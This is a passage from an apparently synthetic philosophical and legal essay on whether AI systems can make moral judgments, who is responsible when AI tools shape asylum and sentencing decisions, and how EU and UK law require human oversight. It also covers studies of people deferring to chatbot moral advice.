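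Semler therefore thinks it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to existing AI systems, even if their output is reliable and accurate. She argues that sentencing the burglar ought to be a moral action, as it is when a judge does it, but a machine's sentencing is mere behaviour. Her reason resembles the second argument of 2015, but it would no longer apply if someone built a machine with the right kind of mental states. She adds that even this machine, if it felt nothing, would be unfit for some roles in the moral community.

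Carissa Véliz, who supervised the thesis, disagrees with her about consciousness. In *Moral zombies* (2021), Véliz argues that moral agents govern themselves by recognising and responding to reasons, and that a being that feels nothing cannot do so. In her view, one has to know what pain is like to understand what it means to inflict it, and for an algorithm "kindness" is at most an item on a list with a number beside it. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, make the related claim that artificial agents cannot understand the value of a human life.

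Véliz's view explains why the indifferent judge is disturbing, but its requirement may be too strict. People born unable to feel physical pain can tell that an assault is wrong. She could answer that they know fear and grief, and can work out the rest from those. But she would then be conceding that someone can understand a harm without having felt it, so it is no longer obvious how much feeling an agent needs.

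### Whether to build artificial moral agents

While philosophers argued over whether machines could make moral judgments, some researchers tried to build machines that would, which they call artificial moral agents. *Machine ethics* summarises the philosopher James Moor's scheme for sorting machines by how ethics enters into their work. An implicit ethical agent has built-in limits that keep it from bad outcomes, such as a chatbot that shows a crisis number whenever someone types the word "suicide". An explicit ethical agent works out what would be right in the situation. A full ethical agent does this too, and has consciousness, intentions and free will.

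A language model that tells the grieving daughter to separate what she knew on Sunday evening from what she learned afterwards looks like an explicit agent. Whether it is one depends on whether it used that distinction to reach its answer or only included it in the wording. The tests described above could help show which. No version of ICE's detention software was an explicit agent, because the software only added up points, and any moral reasoning came from the people who set them.

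The Andersons built an explicit agent on a small scale by programming a robot to remind patients to take their medicine and to decide when to accept a refusal and when to alert a doctor. Ethicists judged a set of sample cases, and a learning program looked for a principle that fitted their verdicts. Roughly, it found that the robot should override a patient's refusal if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would seriously set back the patient's welfare. Although the program learned this principle from examples, anyone could read it and object to it, which isn't possible with the billions of numbers in a language model.

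Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argue in *Moral Machines* (2009) that computers need some capacity to notice and weigh moral considerations, because they already act without direct supervision and in ways their designers cannot predict. In *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges*, Wallach calls machines with this capacity a coming "technological necessity" and gives the example of a computer that must judge whether privacy should override a property right.

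In 2019, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued against the reasons given for building moral machines. They defined a moral machine as one that reasons about right and wrong without human input at the time, and that does more than keep people safe. They denied that such machines are inevitable, because people choose where to put robots. They argued that machines can avoid doing harm without moral reasoning, as a lawnmower does when it stops because a child comes near. They also doubted that people would ever agree on which ethical theory to program.

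Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied in 2021 that human decision-makers also disagree about ethics, yet nobody concludes that humans should stop deciding. They wanted to judge artificial moral agents by their consequences. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues reviewed ten papers published between 2017 and 2024 and found that only Formosa and Ryan's openly favoured developing the technology. Two papers, including van Wynsberghe and Robbins's, were clearly against it, and the other seven were neutral.

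Which side is right seems to depend on the job. A court does not have to use a machine for sentencing, and sentencing always involves more than keeping people safe, so van Wynsberghe and Robbins's argument counts against giving a machine that job. Their advice is harder to follow with general chatbots. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine able to help with almost any task cannot also be good unless it makes moral judgments of its own. The daughter will ask her question whether or not anyone designed the chatbot to answer it. If it refuses, or recites what several traditions teach, that is also a way of treating her, which someone could reasonably call wrong. However, Formosa and Ryan's proposal to judge by consequences requires some way of telling good consequences from bad, which is easier for a medicine robot than for criminal sentencing.

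### Experiments on moral competence

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral competence, the ability to pick out what matters morally in a situation and reach a fitting judgment, from moral agency, the ability to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. Experiments so far have dealt almost entirely with competence, and many measure only what people think of a model's answers.

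In the best-known comparison with an ethicist, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer dilemmas from The Ethicist, the New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and asked 900 Americans to rate both sets of advice. On average, they rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's. In an earlier part of the research, 501 people preferred an older GPT model's explanations of moral judgments to those of ordinary Americans. In a 2024 study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, 299 adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of other people on most measures.

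These ratings show that models can give coherent ethical advice that many people would find acceptable. They are also some evidence of quality, since most adults can recognise a thoughtless answer. But a columnist writes to interest other readers as well as to advise the person who wrote in, and a patient, tidy reply may score better whether or not it is right. If most Americans held a mistaken moral view, a model whose answers reflected that view would still score well.

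Ratings cannot show that a model decided for the right reasons. If 900 people read the ruling of the judge who despised the burglar, they would rate it as highly as the same ruling by a conscientious colleague, because the wording and the penalty would be identical. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes such ratings as "human evaluations of model outputs".

Other researchers have looked at the reasoning itself. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites two examples from 2025. The first is a test called MoReBench, for which experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios should include or avoid. A model can therefore lose marks for ignoring someone's interests even if its final advice is sensible. Models' results on tests of mathematics, coding and science did not predict their results on MoReBench,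 so a model that does well in those subjects may still reason poorly about moral questions.

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They were also more inclined to recommend doing nothing when breaking a moral rule would have done more good overall. In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse with the wording of the question. The same faults appeared in a third study, which used everyday problems from Reddit. The researchers traced these faults to the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot.

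The models' tendency to answer "no" is a clear failure of the functional test. Such a model might say no both when a judge asks "Should I send him to prison?" and when she asks "Should I spare him prison?" The people in the study did not contradict themselves in this way. The models dated from around 2024, and later training may have fixed the problem, but anyone who wants to use a newer model for such questions should first ask each question both ways.

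*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked models what would be morally right, what people would do, and what the model itself would decide when fairness and loyalty conflict. The models identified the fair option as right but predicted that people would often choose loyalty. Their own decisions matched the option they had identified as right. According to the study, this gap between the models' decisions and the behavior they predict can make their advice seem detached from how people live. The gap could equally be a merit, since an adviser who only repeated what most people do would be little use to a woman wondering whether to lie for her brother. The result does show that a model can distinguish what people do from what they ought to do, which is part of competence. It doesn't settle whether people should rely on a competent machine for moral advice.

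### Which objections depend on consciousness

In paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV denies that machines can make moral judgments. No benchmark result could change this, because in Catholic teaching a moral judgment is an act of conscience, by which a person recognises whether something he is about to do, or has done, is good or bad. *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that the Vatican published in January 2025, says that only a human being is truly a moral agent, who decides freely and accepts the consequences.

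Machines' lack of consciousness is only part of the Church's argument. The Church accepts that animals suffer but does not think they have consciences, so the ability to feel pain would not by itself make a machine capable of moral judgment.

The other objections differ in the same way, and it matters which of them a critic has in mind.

| Premise | Does it depend on consciousness? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can write out moral judgment as rules | No |
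| Machines only follow rules that programmers wrote | No, and it is untrue of language models |
| Judging requires adjusting principles and cases to fit each other | No, unless only a conscious being can do it |
| Deciding for a reason requires beliefs and desires | Only if these require consciousness, which functionalists deny |
| Existing models lack mental states and respond poorly to moral reasons | No, according to Semler |
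| Understanding harm requires having felt something | Yes |
| Moral judgment is an act of a free person's conscience | Partly, but consciousness would not be enough |

Better models could overcome the objections that do not depend on consciousness, and experiments could show that they had. Experiments cannot yet settle the premise about feeling, because there is no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything. A language model trained on human writing will describe grief convincingly whether or not it feels any. A legislature that barred machines from sentencing solely for lack of feeling would not know when to lift the ban, and a company that wanted it lifted would have an incentive to build a machine that seemed to feel.

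## Who is responsible when a machine contributes to the decision

Nobody proposes to punish a language model for a wrong asylum refusal, so if anyone is responsible, it must be someone who built the model, bought it or relied on it. But each of these people may be able to show that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the model did. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would make this situation common.

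### The argument for a gap

Matthias argues that a person who follows an ordinary machine's operating manual has control and accepts responsibility, because the manual sets out what the machine will do. A man who burns his house down while using a candle normally is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. No manual can list everything a learning machine might do, because its behaviour depends partly on data and experience. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor while he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's owner did not instruct the lift to do it.

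His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have known the relevant facts.
2. The people who build and use a learning machine do not have enough control over what it does in a particular case, and cannot foresee it.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So when such a machine causes harm, sometimes nobody is responsible.

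The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and the more it chooses for itself, the less they control it. The commander who sent it accepted a risk, as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will stray, but the aircraft, unlike a shell, picks its own target. Sparrow thinks the machine could be responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires real suffering. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not fully control but are too young to be held responsible for them.

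Sparrow adds the moral premise that someone must be able to accept responsibility for each person an army kills. He writes that otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin, and he concludes that using such weapons is wrong. A state that might send a refugee back to her persecutors presumably owes her at least as much as it owes an enemy soldier. If the other premises hold, the argument therefore applies to asylum too.

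Responsibility can be unclear even when a human makes the final decision. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong and the pilot fires, it is unclear how responsible he is, because he had to rely on the computer. A caseworker who decides an asylum claim from an AI summary is in a similar position but has more time.

### Four people and one faulty summary

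The Ethiopian woman explained on page 41 of her interview that she had kept quiet about her detention because she feared the interpreter. The summary left this out, and the caseworker refused her claim. Suppose a tribunal overturns the refusal a year later, and she asks who was responsible for the lost year.

Two groups of developers worked on the tool. The company that trained the language model knew nothing about her and sold a general product with known limitations. The Home Office team had more control, because it wrote the model's instructions and the form for marking summaries. It could have predicted that some summaries would mention an inconsistency and drop the explanation, even if it could not have predicted that page 41 would disappear.

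Matthias would not accept this as foresight. He says in a footnote that statistics about a machine's reliability do not guarantee that it will avoid errors, and so do not help to settle who is responsible. That seems too strict. A haulage company that skips its brake checks cannot know which lorry will crash, or when, but it is still to blame for the crash. The second premise holds for the details of what a learning machine does, but often not for the kinds of mistake it makes.

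A minister who approves such a tool has no influence over a particular summary but does control whether caseworkers use the tool, how many summaries specialists check, and whether applicants see them. Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines, because nothing simpler could handle tasks such as traffic control. But asylum offices managed without AI summaries until recently, so a minister who introduces them is making a choice and can reasonably be expected to defend it.

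The caseworker's manager is easy to overlook. She didn't write the software or decide any claims, but if she counts how many claims each person decides in a week and never asks whether they opened the transcripts, she makes it likely that her staff will rely on the summaries.

The caseworker had the transcript and could have read page 41 in two minutes. This makes his case different from another of Matthias's examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas. Matthias considers having an expert check each diagnosis, but points out that the program is for places without one. An asylum office employs caseworkers to be the experts. If the caseworker had time to read the transcript and did not, he was careless. If the manager's targets left him no time, she deserves more of the blame, though he could have objected.

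In this version of the story, several people are responsible. Kiener (2025) thinks this is usual with AI, and that the difficulty is too many responsible people rather than too few. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, similarly uses the military chain of command to determine who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. A ministry has a chain of command too, but when many people each contribute a little, each can blame the others, and a person with a complaint may never get it resolved. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it is much older than AI.

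A responsibility gap in Matthias's sense would require different facts. Suppose the Home Office tested the tool thoroughly and checked it often, and the caseworker had enough time and read the whole transcript, including page 41. But because he had read the summary first, he already thought of her silence as suspicious and gave her explanation too little weight without noticing. Perhaps nobody is to blame. But a colleague's casual remark about Ethiopian claims could have had the same effect on him. *Find the Gap* argues that people routinely lack full knowledge and control of their actions, and that if this were enough to remove responsibility, we could make no sense of human responsibility either.

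### Whether there is a gap, and whether it matters

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. If the harm can be traced to a human, that person is responsible. If it can't, nobody deserves blame, and it is a mistake to demand a culprit. This reply works for blame, but it is less satisfying for the woman, who may accept that nobody deserves punishment and still think that someone owes her an explanation.

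Tigard also suggests responding to harm by taking measures against the people associated with a machine, or by improving the machine. *Mele’s Digital Zygote*, a 2025 paper on neural networks, objects that repairing a faulty network afterwards does nothing to stop developers from releasing unsafe products. In the woman's case, better instructions would help later applicants but would not show whether the Home Office should have introduced the tool when it did.

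The philosopher Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, says a responsibility gap exists only if nobody is responsible and the machine's autonomy is the reason. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks. She cannot predict what it will do, but if it injures someone she is to blame, because she was negligent. A gap can therefore arise only if everyone took proper care and meant no harm. But people who take proper care with an ordinary machine are not usually to blame for accidents either. Königs asks his opponents what behaviour a machine's autonomy excuses that would otherwise deserve blame, and he thinks nobody has given a clear answer.

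Königs also doubts that a responsibility gap would matter much if there were one. He is not convinced by the fear that gaps would encourage harmful behaviour, or by Sparrow's worry about just war. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that nobody can coherently accept that responsibility gaps exist and be indifferent to them. They disagree mostly about words, since Königs defines a gap without assuming that anyone ought to be responsible.

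He successfully challenges the claim that using learning machines excuses everyone from blame. But he deliberately sets aside the problem of many hands, which is more serious in a government department. Officials have less reason to be careful if they know nobody will be able to prove whose carelessness caused a wrong refusal, even if in principle someone was to blame.

### Taking responsibility willingly

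Another reply is that someone can volunteer to fill a responsibility gap. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check", by which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A home secretary could do the same for an asylum tool.

This is unlikely to work for blame. A mother who says she accepts the blame for her adult son's burglary does not become guilty of it. In *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?*, Maximilian Kiener asks whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI just by saying so, as they can give permission just by consenting. He rejects the blank check and defends a more modest power to make oneself answerable. The head of asylum operations could write to the woman, "I authorised this tool, and I will find out what happened to your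 claim and explain it to you." He would then owe her an explanation, even if he had done nothing wrong and might not have owed her one before.

This is attractive, but if taking responsibility is voluntary, people can decline it, and the officials with the most to explain are probably the least likely to volunteer. A department could solve this by making the promise part of the job, so that whoever approves a tool must answer for it from the start.

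### Blame, liability and answerability

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "responsible" to mean different things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the responsibility gap is several separate problems. Three kinds of responsibility matter most for the woman's refusal.

| | What it involves | Whether it requires fault | Who bears it for the wrong refusal |
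|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | Deserving criticism or punishment | Yes | Anyone who was careless, such as a caseworker who skipped the transcript |
| Liability | Owing compensation or another remedy | Not always | The Home Office |
| Answerability | Having to give the reasons and listen to objections | No | The caseworker for the refusal, the minister for the tool |

A gap in liability is the easiest kind of responsibility gap to close. A law can require a department to pay for harm its software causes even if no one proves fault, just as an employer often has to pay for an employee's mistake.

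A gap in answerability is harder to close, and can exist even when someone is clearly to blame. If the woman asks the caseworker why he disbelieved her, he can truthfully answer that he thought her only explanation was that she had been asked to be brief, but that is not what she told the interviewer. If she then asks why the summary left out page 41, she may find that nobody knows. The model's explanation would not be reliable.

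*Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* describes demanding answers as a way to find out who is responsible. The woman's questions would lead from the caseworker to the summary, and then to whoever approved it. But she can only ask about a summary if she knows there was one, and Home Office applicants normally do not know.

### The nearest human

When a car crashes, its crumple zone absorbs the impact and protects the people inside. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they could not control. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes her concern that people will blame the user of a self-driving car, who had no say in its design, instead of the companies that own and control the technology.

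The caseworker would easily become a crumple zone, taking the blame for the wider system, because his name is on the refusal letter and the official rule requires him to read all the evidence. If the manager gave him 20 minutes for a 50-page transcript, he could not follow the rule, but an inquiry that looked only at the rule would blame him. The department could then retrain him and keep the tool and the targets.

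People's wish to see someone punished makes this more likely. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes Danaher's earlier argument that when a machine causes harm, people look for someone to punish even if no human deserves it, and may pick a scapegoat. Sparrow saw the same danger in war, and concluded that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to the people they might kill, if nobody is responsible, or to the officer blamed for something he did not control.

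However, someone could use Elish's point as an excuse. A caseworker who has the transcript and a free afternoon to read it, but never opens it, is not a scapegoat. Whether he deserves the blame depends on what he was able to do, and his job description is not enough to establish that.

### Tragic choices

Danaher thinks we should welcome some responsibility gaps. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which no decision can satisfy every moral obligation. A doctor may have time to save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80. She can have good reasons for her choice and still feel for years that she failed the patient who died.

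According to Danaher, people deal with such choices by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by making the choice and living with it, or by leaving it to somebody else. Leaving it to another person only moves the distress to them. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that users do not have to. A machine can make the choice without suffering. But this relieves people only if nobody holds them responsible for the machine's choice, so they have to accept a gap in responsibility to get the benefit.

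Danaher adds that the choice must really be tragic, and that the machine must be reliable and take account of the values in conflict. People should also make enough moral choices themselves to stay good at making them. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher replies that deciding to use an arbitrator can be blameless even when the arbitrator's decision is painful, and that people should not have to bear blame for tragic choices.

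Sentencing seems to fit his argument in one respect. The 22-year-old burglar's youth counts both for and against him, so the judge will leave some legitimate concern unmet whatever she does. But in sentencing the burglar, the court also tells him that he is responsible for what he did. It would be strange to hold him to account through a decision for which nobody was accountable.

Danaher's other examples do not fit sentencing well either. He describes two farmers who take a dispute over a field to an arbitrator. They might both agree to this, but the burglar has no choice about who sentences him. Danaher suggests that insurance funds could compensate people when a machine's decision does unexpected harm. Money would not give the burglar back six months in prison, and he would first have to show that his sentence was too long. Danaher also argues that tragic choices may be better made by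 an opaque system that hides how it balanced the conflicting values. But a defendant needs to know how the court balanced them to tell whether he has grounds for appeal.

His argument does apply to some court decisions. If two offenders are equally suitable for the last place on a drug treatment programme, a judge could let a computer choose between them, or draw lots, and nobody should blame her for the result. It does not apply to most asylum decisions. An official may be very unsure whether a woman is a refugee, but if she is, he has no conflicting duty to send her back.

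### Decisions based solely on automation

Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring human involvement in decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and insist that a human intervene.

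A separate EU directive covers police and criminal courts. It forbids fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. Neither law permanently rules out an AI judge, because a legislature could authorise one as long as defendants had that right.

The word "solely" creates an obvious way around Article 22, since an organisation can have a person approve whatever the software proposes. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor credit score, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

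The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the woman could not exercise her rights, because SCHUFA would deny having decided anything and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling closes this answerability gap by making the producer of the score answerable too.

Northpointe was in a similar position with COMPAS. The ruling was about credit, and European criminal courts fall under the directive instead of the GDPR, but the reasoning would be easy to extend. It is harder to extend to a summary. A caseworker may rely on a summary as heavily as a bank relies on a score, but the tool that wrote it has not evaluated the applicant in any obvious sense.

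### Britain's 2025 law

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell the person affected and let them respond, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Someone who wants a human involved must therefore usually ask after the decision has been made.

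The older, stricter approach still applies to sensitive data such as a person's religion, ethnic origin, health or political opinions. Asylum claims contain a lot of this data, because the Refugee Convention protects people from persecution on several of those grounds. The Home Office therefore could not rely on the new general rule alone to let a program decide asylum claims.

The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This is better than "solely" alone, since approving every proposal unread would not count as meaningful involvement by a caseworker. But the Act does not spell out what makes involvement meaningful, and it lets a minister do so in regulations, so a government that wanted faster decisions could set the standard low.

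### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if they help authorities examine asylum claims, including by assessing the reliability of evidence, or if they help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limitations, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

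Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from high-risk status if it meets one of four conditions and poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. One condition is that the system performs only a "preparatory task" for an assessment. The Act's introductory text gives examples such as indexing, searching and processing text, and translating documents. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so it could not apply to a score like COMPAS.

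The Act does not bind the Home Office, but a German or French asylum office might want to use a similar summary tool. The supplier could argue that the tool only processes text before a human assesses the claim. This argument is flawed because leaving page 41 out of the woman's summary influenced the outcome. "Preparatory" describes when a tool is used, and a tool used early can still determine what the official believes.

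The supplier first makes this judgment itself. It must document its assessment and register the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that national authorities can ask to see the assessment. But the amendments removed two items from the registration form, including a short summary of why the supplier considers the system exempt. An outsider who suspects that a court's research tool does more than preparatory work will therefore have less information.

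The amendments also postponed the rules on high-risk systems because, according to the EU, technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as predicting crime solely from a person's profile | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to make clear to people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
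| High-risk rules for new systems in justice, migration and asylum | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for systems already in use by public authorities on that date | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A system already in use must comply before 2030 if its design changes significantly after December 2027. Without such a change, an asylum office that installs a tool in November 2027 has nearly three years before the Act requires proper oversight of it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes transparency as the main new duty since August 2026. That duty matters more to the makers of a chatbot like Father Justin than to an asylum office whose applicants never see the software.

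Until the high-risk rules apply, an applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on data protection law, national law and the courts. The amendments also weakened the duty, already in force, to make sure that staff know enough about AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### What a reviewer needs

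A law that requires a human reviewer may produce the person Elish describes, someone who signs the decision and takes the blame but could not have changed it. Whether the reviewer has real control depends on four things that an outsider can check.

If it takes an hour to read an interview properly and the target allows 20 minutes, even a conscientious reviewer cannot check the summary properly. An office that expects to save nearly all the reading time is therefore planning for its staff not to check. An inspector can compare the workload with how long the reading takes without the tool.

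Access to the source material matters just as much. A caseworker with the transcript can find page 41, but a judge with a COMPAS chart cannot find out how much the defendant's age counted. If suppliers keep that information secret, the judge can reject the score but cannot check it. Reading the transcript before the summary also helps a person notice what the summary left out, because someone who starts with the summary may see only what they then expect to find.

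Competence means knowing both the subject and how the tool goes wrong. A caseworker who understands why people conceal abuse from an interpreter will look for that kind of explanation when an account is inconsistent. If he also knows that summaries tend to keep inconsistencies and drop the reasons for them, he will know where to look. General training about AI is unlikely to teach him either of these things.

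Finally, a reviewer needs real authority to refuse. The formal power to overrule the software, which ICE's officers had, is not enough. If he must justify every disagreement in writing but can agree with one click, most of the pressure is to agree. An employer could ask for a short reason in both cases and make sure that disagreement does not count against him in performance reviews.

Even with all four, a reviewer may stop paying attention, especially if the tool is usually right. Airport baggage screeners have the same problem, so some X-ray machines insert false images of weapons to test whether they notice. An asylum office could do something similar with faulty summaries, and stop any decision based on one before it took effect. If caseworkers missed most of the faults, the office would know its human check was not working, and the manager and the minister could no longer claim they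 had not foreseen the next wrong refusal.

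## What delegating does to the person who delegates

Even if someone is accountable for every decision, delegating may change the people who delegate. An official who accepts a machine's verdicts for years may lose the ability to reach his own, or let the machine do things he would have refused to do himself. Philosophers were debating part of this problem before language models existed, under the name moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it, without understanding the reasons for it.

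### Trusting someone else's verdict

Most people would take a zoologist's word for where arctic foxes live, but it seems odder to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend says so. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains the difference in terms of moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. People develop these abilities by practice, so a verdict without reasons cannot supply them. A person who acts on such a verdict may do the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Hills does not object to advice that the listener assesses critically.

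Suppose the Ethiopian woman is in danger only in her home region, and the caseworker must decide whether it is reasonable to expect her to live in the capital. He thinks it is. A machine gives the opposite answer without an explanation, and he accepts that answer because he trusts the machine more than his own judgment. If the machine is right, she gets the protection she is owed. But the next applicant has a brother in the capital, and the caseworker cannot tell whether the brother matters, because he never learned why it was unreasonable to expect the woman to live there.

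David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that people must minimise their risk of wronging others, other things being equal, and that this sometimes requires deferring to a moral expert. His example concerns his own country, Israel. When a conflict breaks out, he tends to share the nationalist fervour around him and regret it weeks later, while his colleague Alon takes a sober view from the start. Enoch concludes that he should adopt Alon's opinion of the next conflict.

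The caseworker may have a similar weakness if, for example, he has caught several applicants lying this week and has become too hard on everyone. If the machine is more likely to be right, his wish to think for himself is a poor reason to risk sending a refugee back. Hills also accepts that people with good reason to distrust their own judgment may sometimes do better to defer.

Enoch had evidence that he could trust Alon's judgment, though, because he came to agree with him whenever he calmed down. The caseworker could look for similar evidence by comparing the machine's verdicts with his own on his better days. This would reveal errors caused by his bad moods, but not those caused by a prejudice he has every day.

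Knutzen argues in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency* that people should normally work out moral questions for themselves, but should defer when they must act soon, the stakes are high and someone else is better placed to judge. How long they go on deferring also matters. A student who accepts his professor's conclusion in class and later works out the reasons has done little wrong. If the professor's word is still his only reason 20 years later, he cannot properly justify his view to anyone, and he has nothing to contribute when others try to correct a mistaken moral rule.

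Knutzen supposes that urgent, high-stakes cases are rare for most people, but they are an asylum caseworker's ordinary work. If he should defer to the machine in each of them, he will defer for his whole career, which is the lasting dependence Knutzen warns against. It is probably best to let the caseworker rely on the machine today, if he has good evidence that it judges better, but require him to learn the reasons before he decides the next such case. His department would have to give him time to learn them. He also has to explain to the applicant why she must move to the capital, and the machine's recommendation alone does not explain that.

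Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes that people treat an AI system's answer as one reason among others instead of a replacement for their own reasons. He says they should hold back from deferring if the question lies outside the system's validated field, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or they know something the system probably did not consider. The first condition is a serious obstacle to deferring to a system's moral verdicts, since validating the system requires a set of right answers to compare its answers with.

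### Persuaded by reasons or by the recommendation

If the machine had shown the caseworker that the woman has two small children and knows nobody in the capital, he could have changed his mind without deferring to it. He can judge for himself whether those facts make the move unreasonable, and they would matter just as much if a stranger had mentioned them.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested whether people use a chatbot's moral advice this way. In one of their dilemmas, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online. In the first experiment, 189 people in Britain read advice written by GPT-4o. The advice influenced participants about equally whether they were told it came from ChatGPT or from a philosopher with a doctorate, although they rated the philosopher as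 more reliable.

In the second experiment, 490 people first watched a chatbot give either sensible or ridiculous advice on other problems. The ridiculous chatbot told one person whose teammates were not doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and buy potted plants. People rated it much worse than the sensible one, but its later advice on the dilemma influenced them just as much.

The third experiment tested whether the chatbot's reasons mattered. The chatbot advised all 663 participants to take the selfish option, such as selling the laptop online. Some read good reasons for this, some read only the recommendation and a restatement of the facts, and some read absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated. People who read no reasons moved about 7 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale, and those who read good reasons did not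 move significantly further. People who read absurd reasons moved about 7 points away from the selfish option.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as it seems good enough. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result for a dilemma about sacrificing someone to save others. But the reasons for selling a laptop at a higher price are obvious, so a recommendation without reasons may have prompted people to reconsider what they already knew. A caseworker would find it harder to guess the reasons for a verdict on relocation. Still, a department cannot assume that its staff will reflect on a recommendation just because the software gives reasons for it.

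### Sharing the responsibility with a machine

People may also involve a machine because it makes an uncomfortable decision easier to live with. In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide money with another, who has no say. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide and let them involve ChatGPT, which carried out the transfer by telling the recipient a payment code. Around 35% involved ChatGPT, even though this made the experiment take much longer, and they gave the recipient significantly less. A control condition used the same procedure with an ordinary computer program instead of ChatGPT.

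Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, and those with a more generous disposition, who would normally give more, were more likely to do so. ChatGPT therefore did not simply attract selfish people, which supports the researchers' explanation that it reduced the discomfort of keeping the money. ChatGPT carried out the transfer but did not choose the amount, yet people apparently still shifted some responsibility to it. A caseworker might similarly feel less responsible for a decision after reading a machine-written summary, even one that proposes no decision.

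Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, studied delegation without the financial temptation. Participants could either choose between donating $5 for a mosquito net for one child and $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children, or delegate the choice. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten. In a first study of 800 people, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI, compared with 6.75% when it was another participant. In a second study of more than 4,800 Germans and Americans, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

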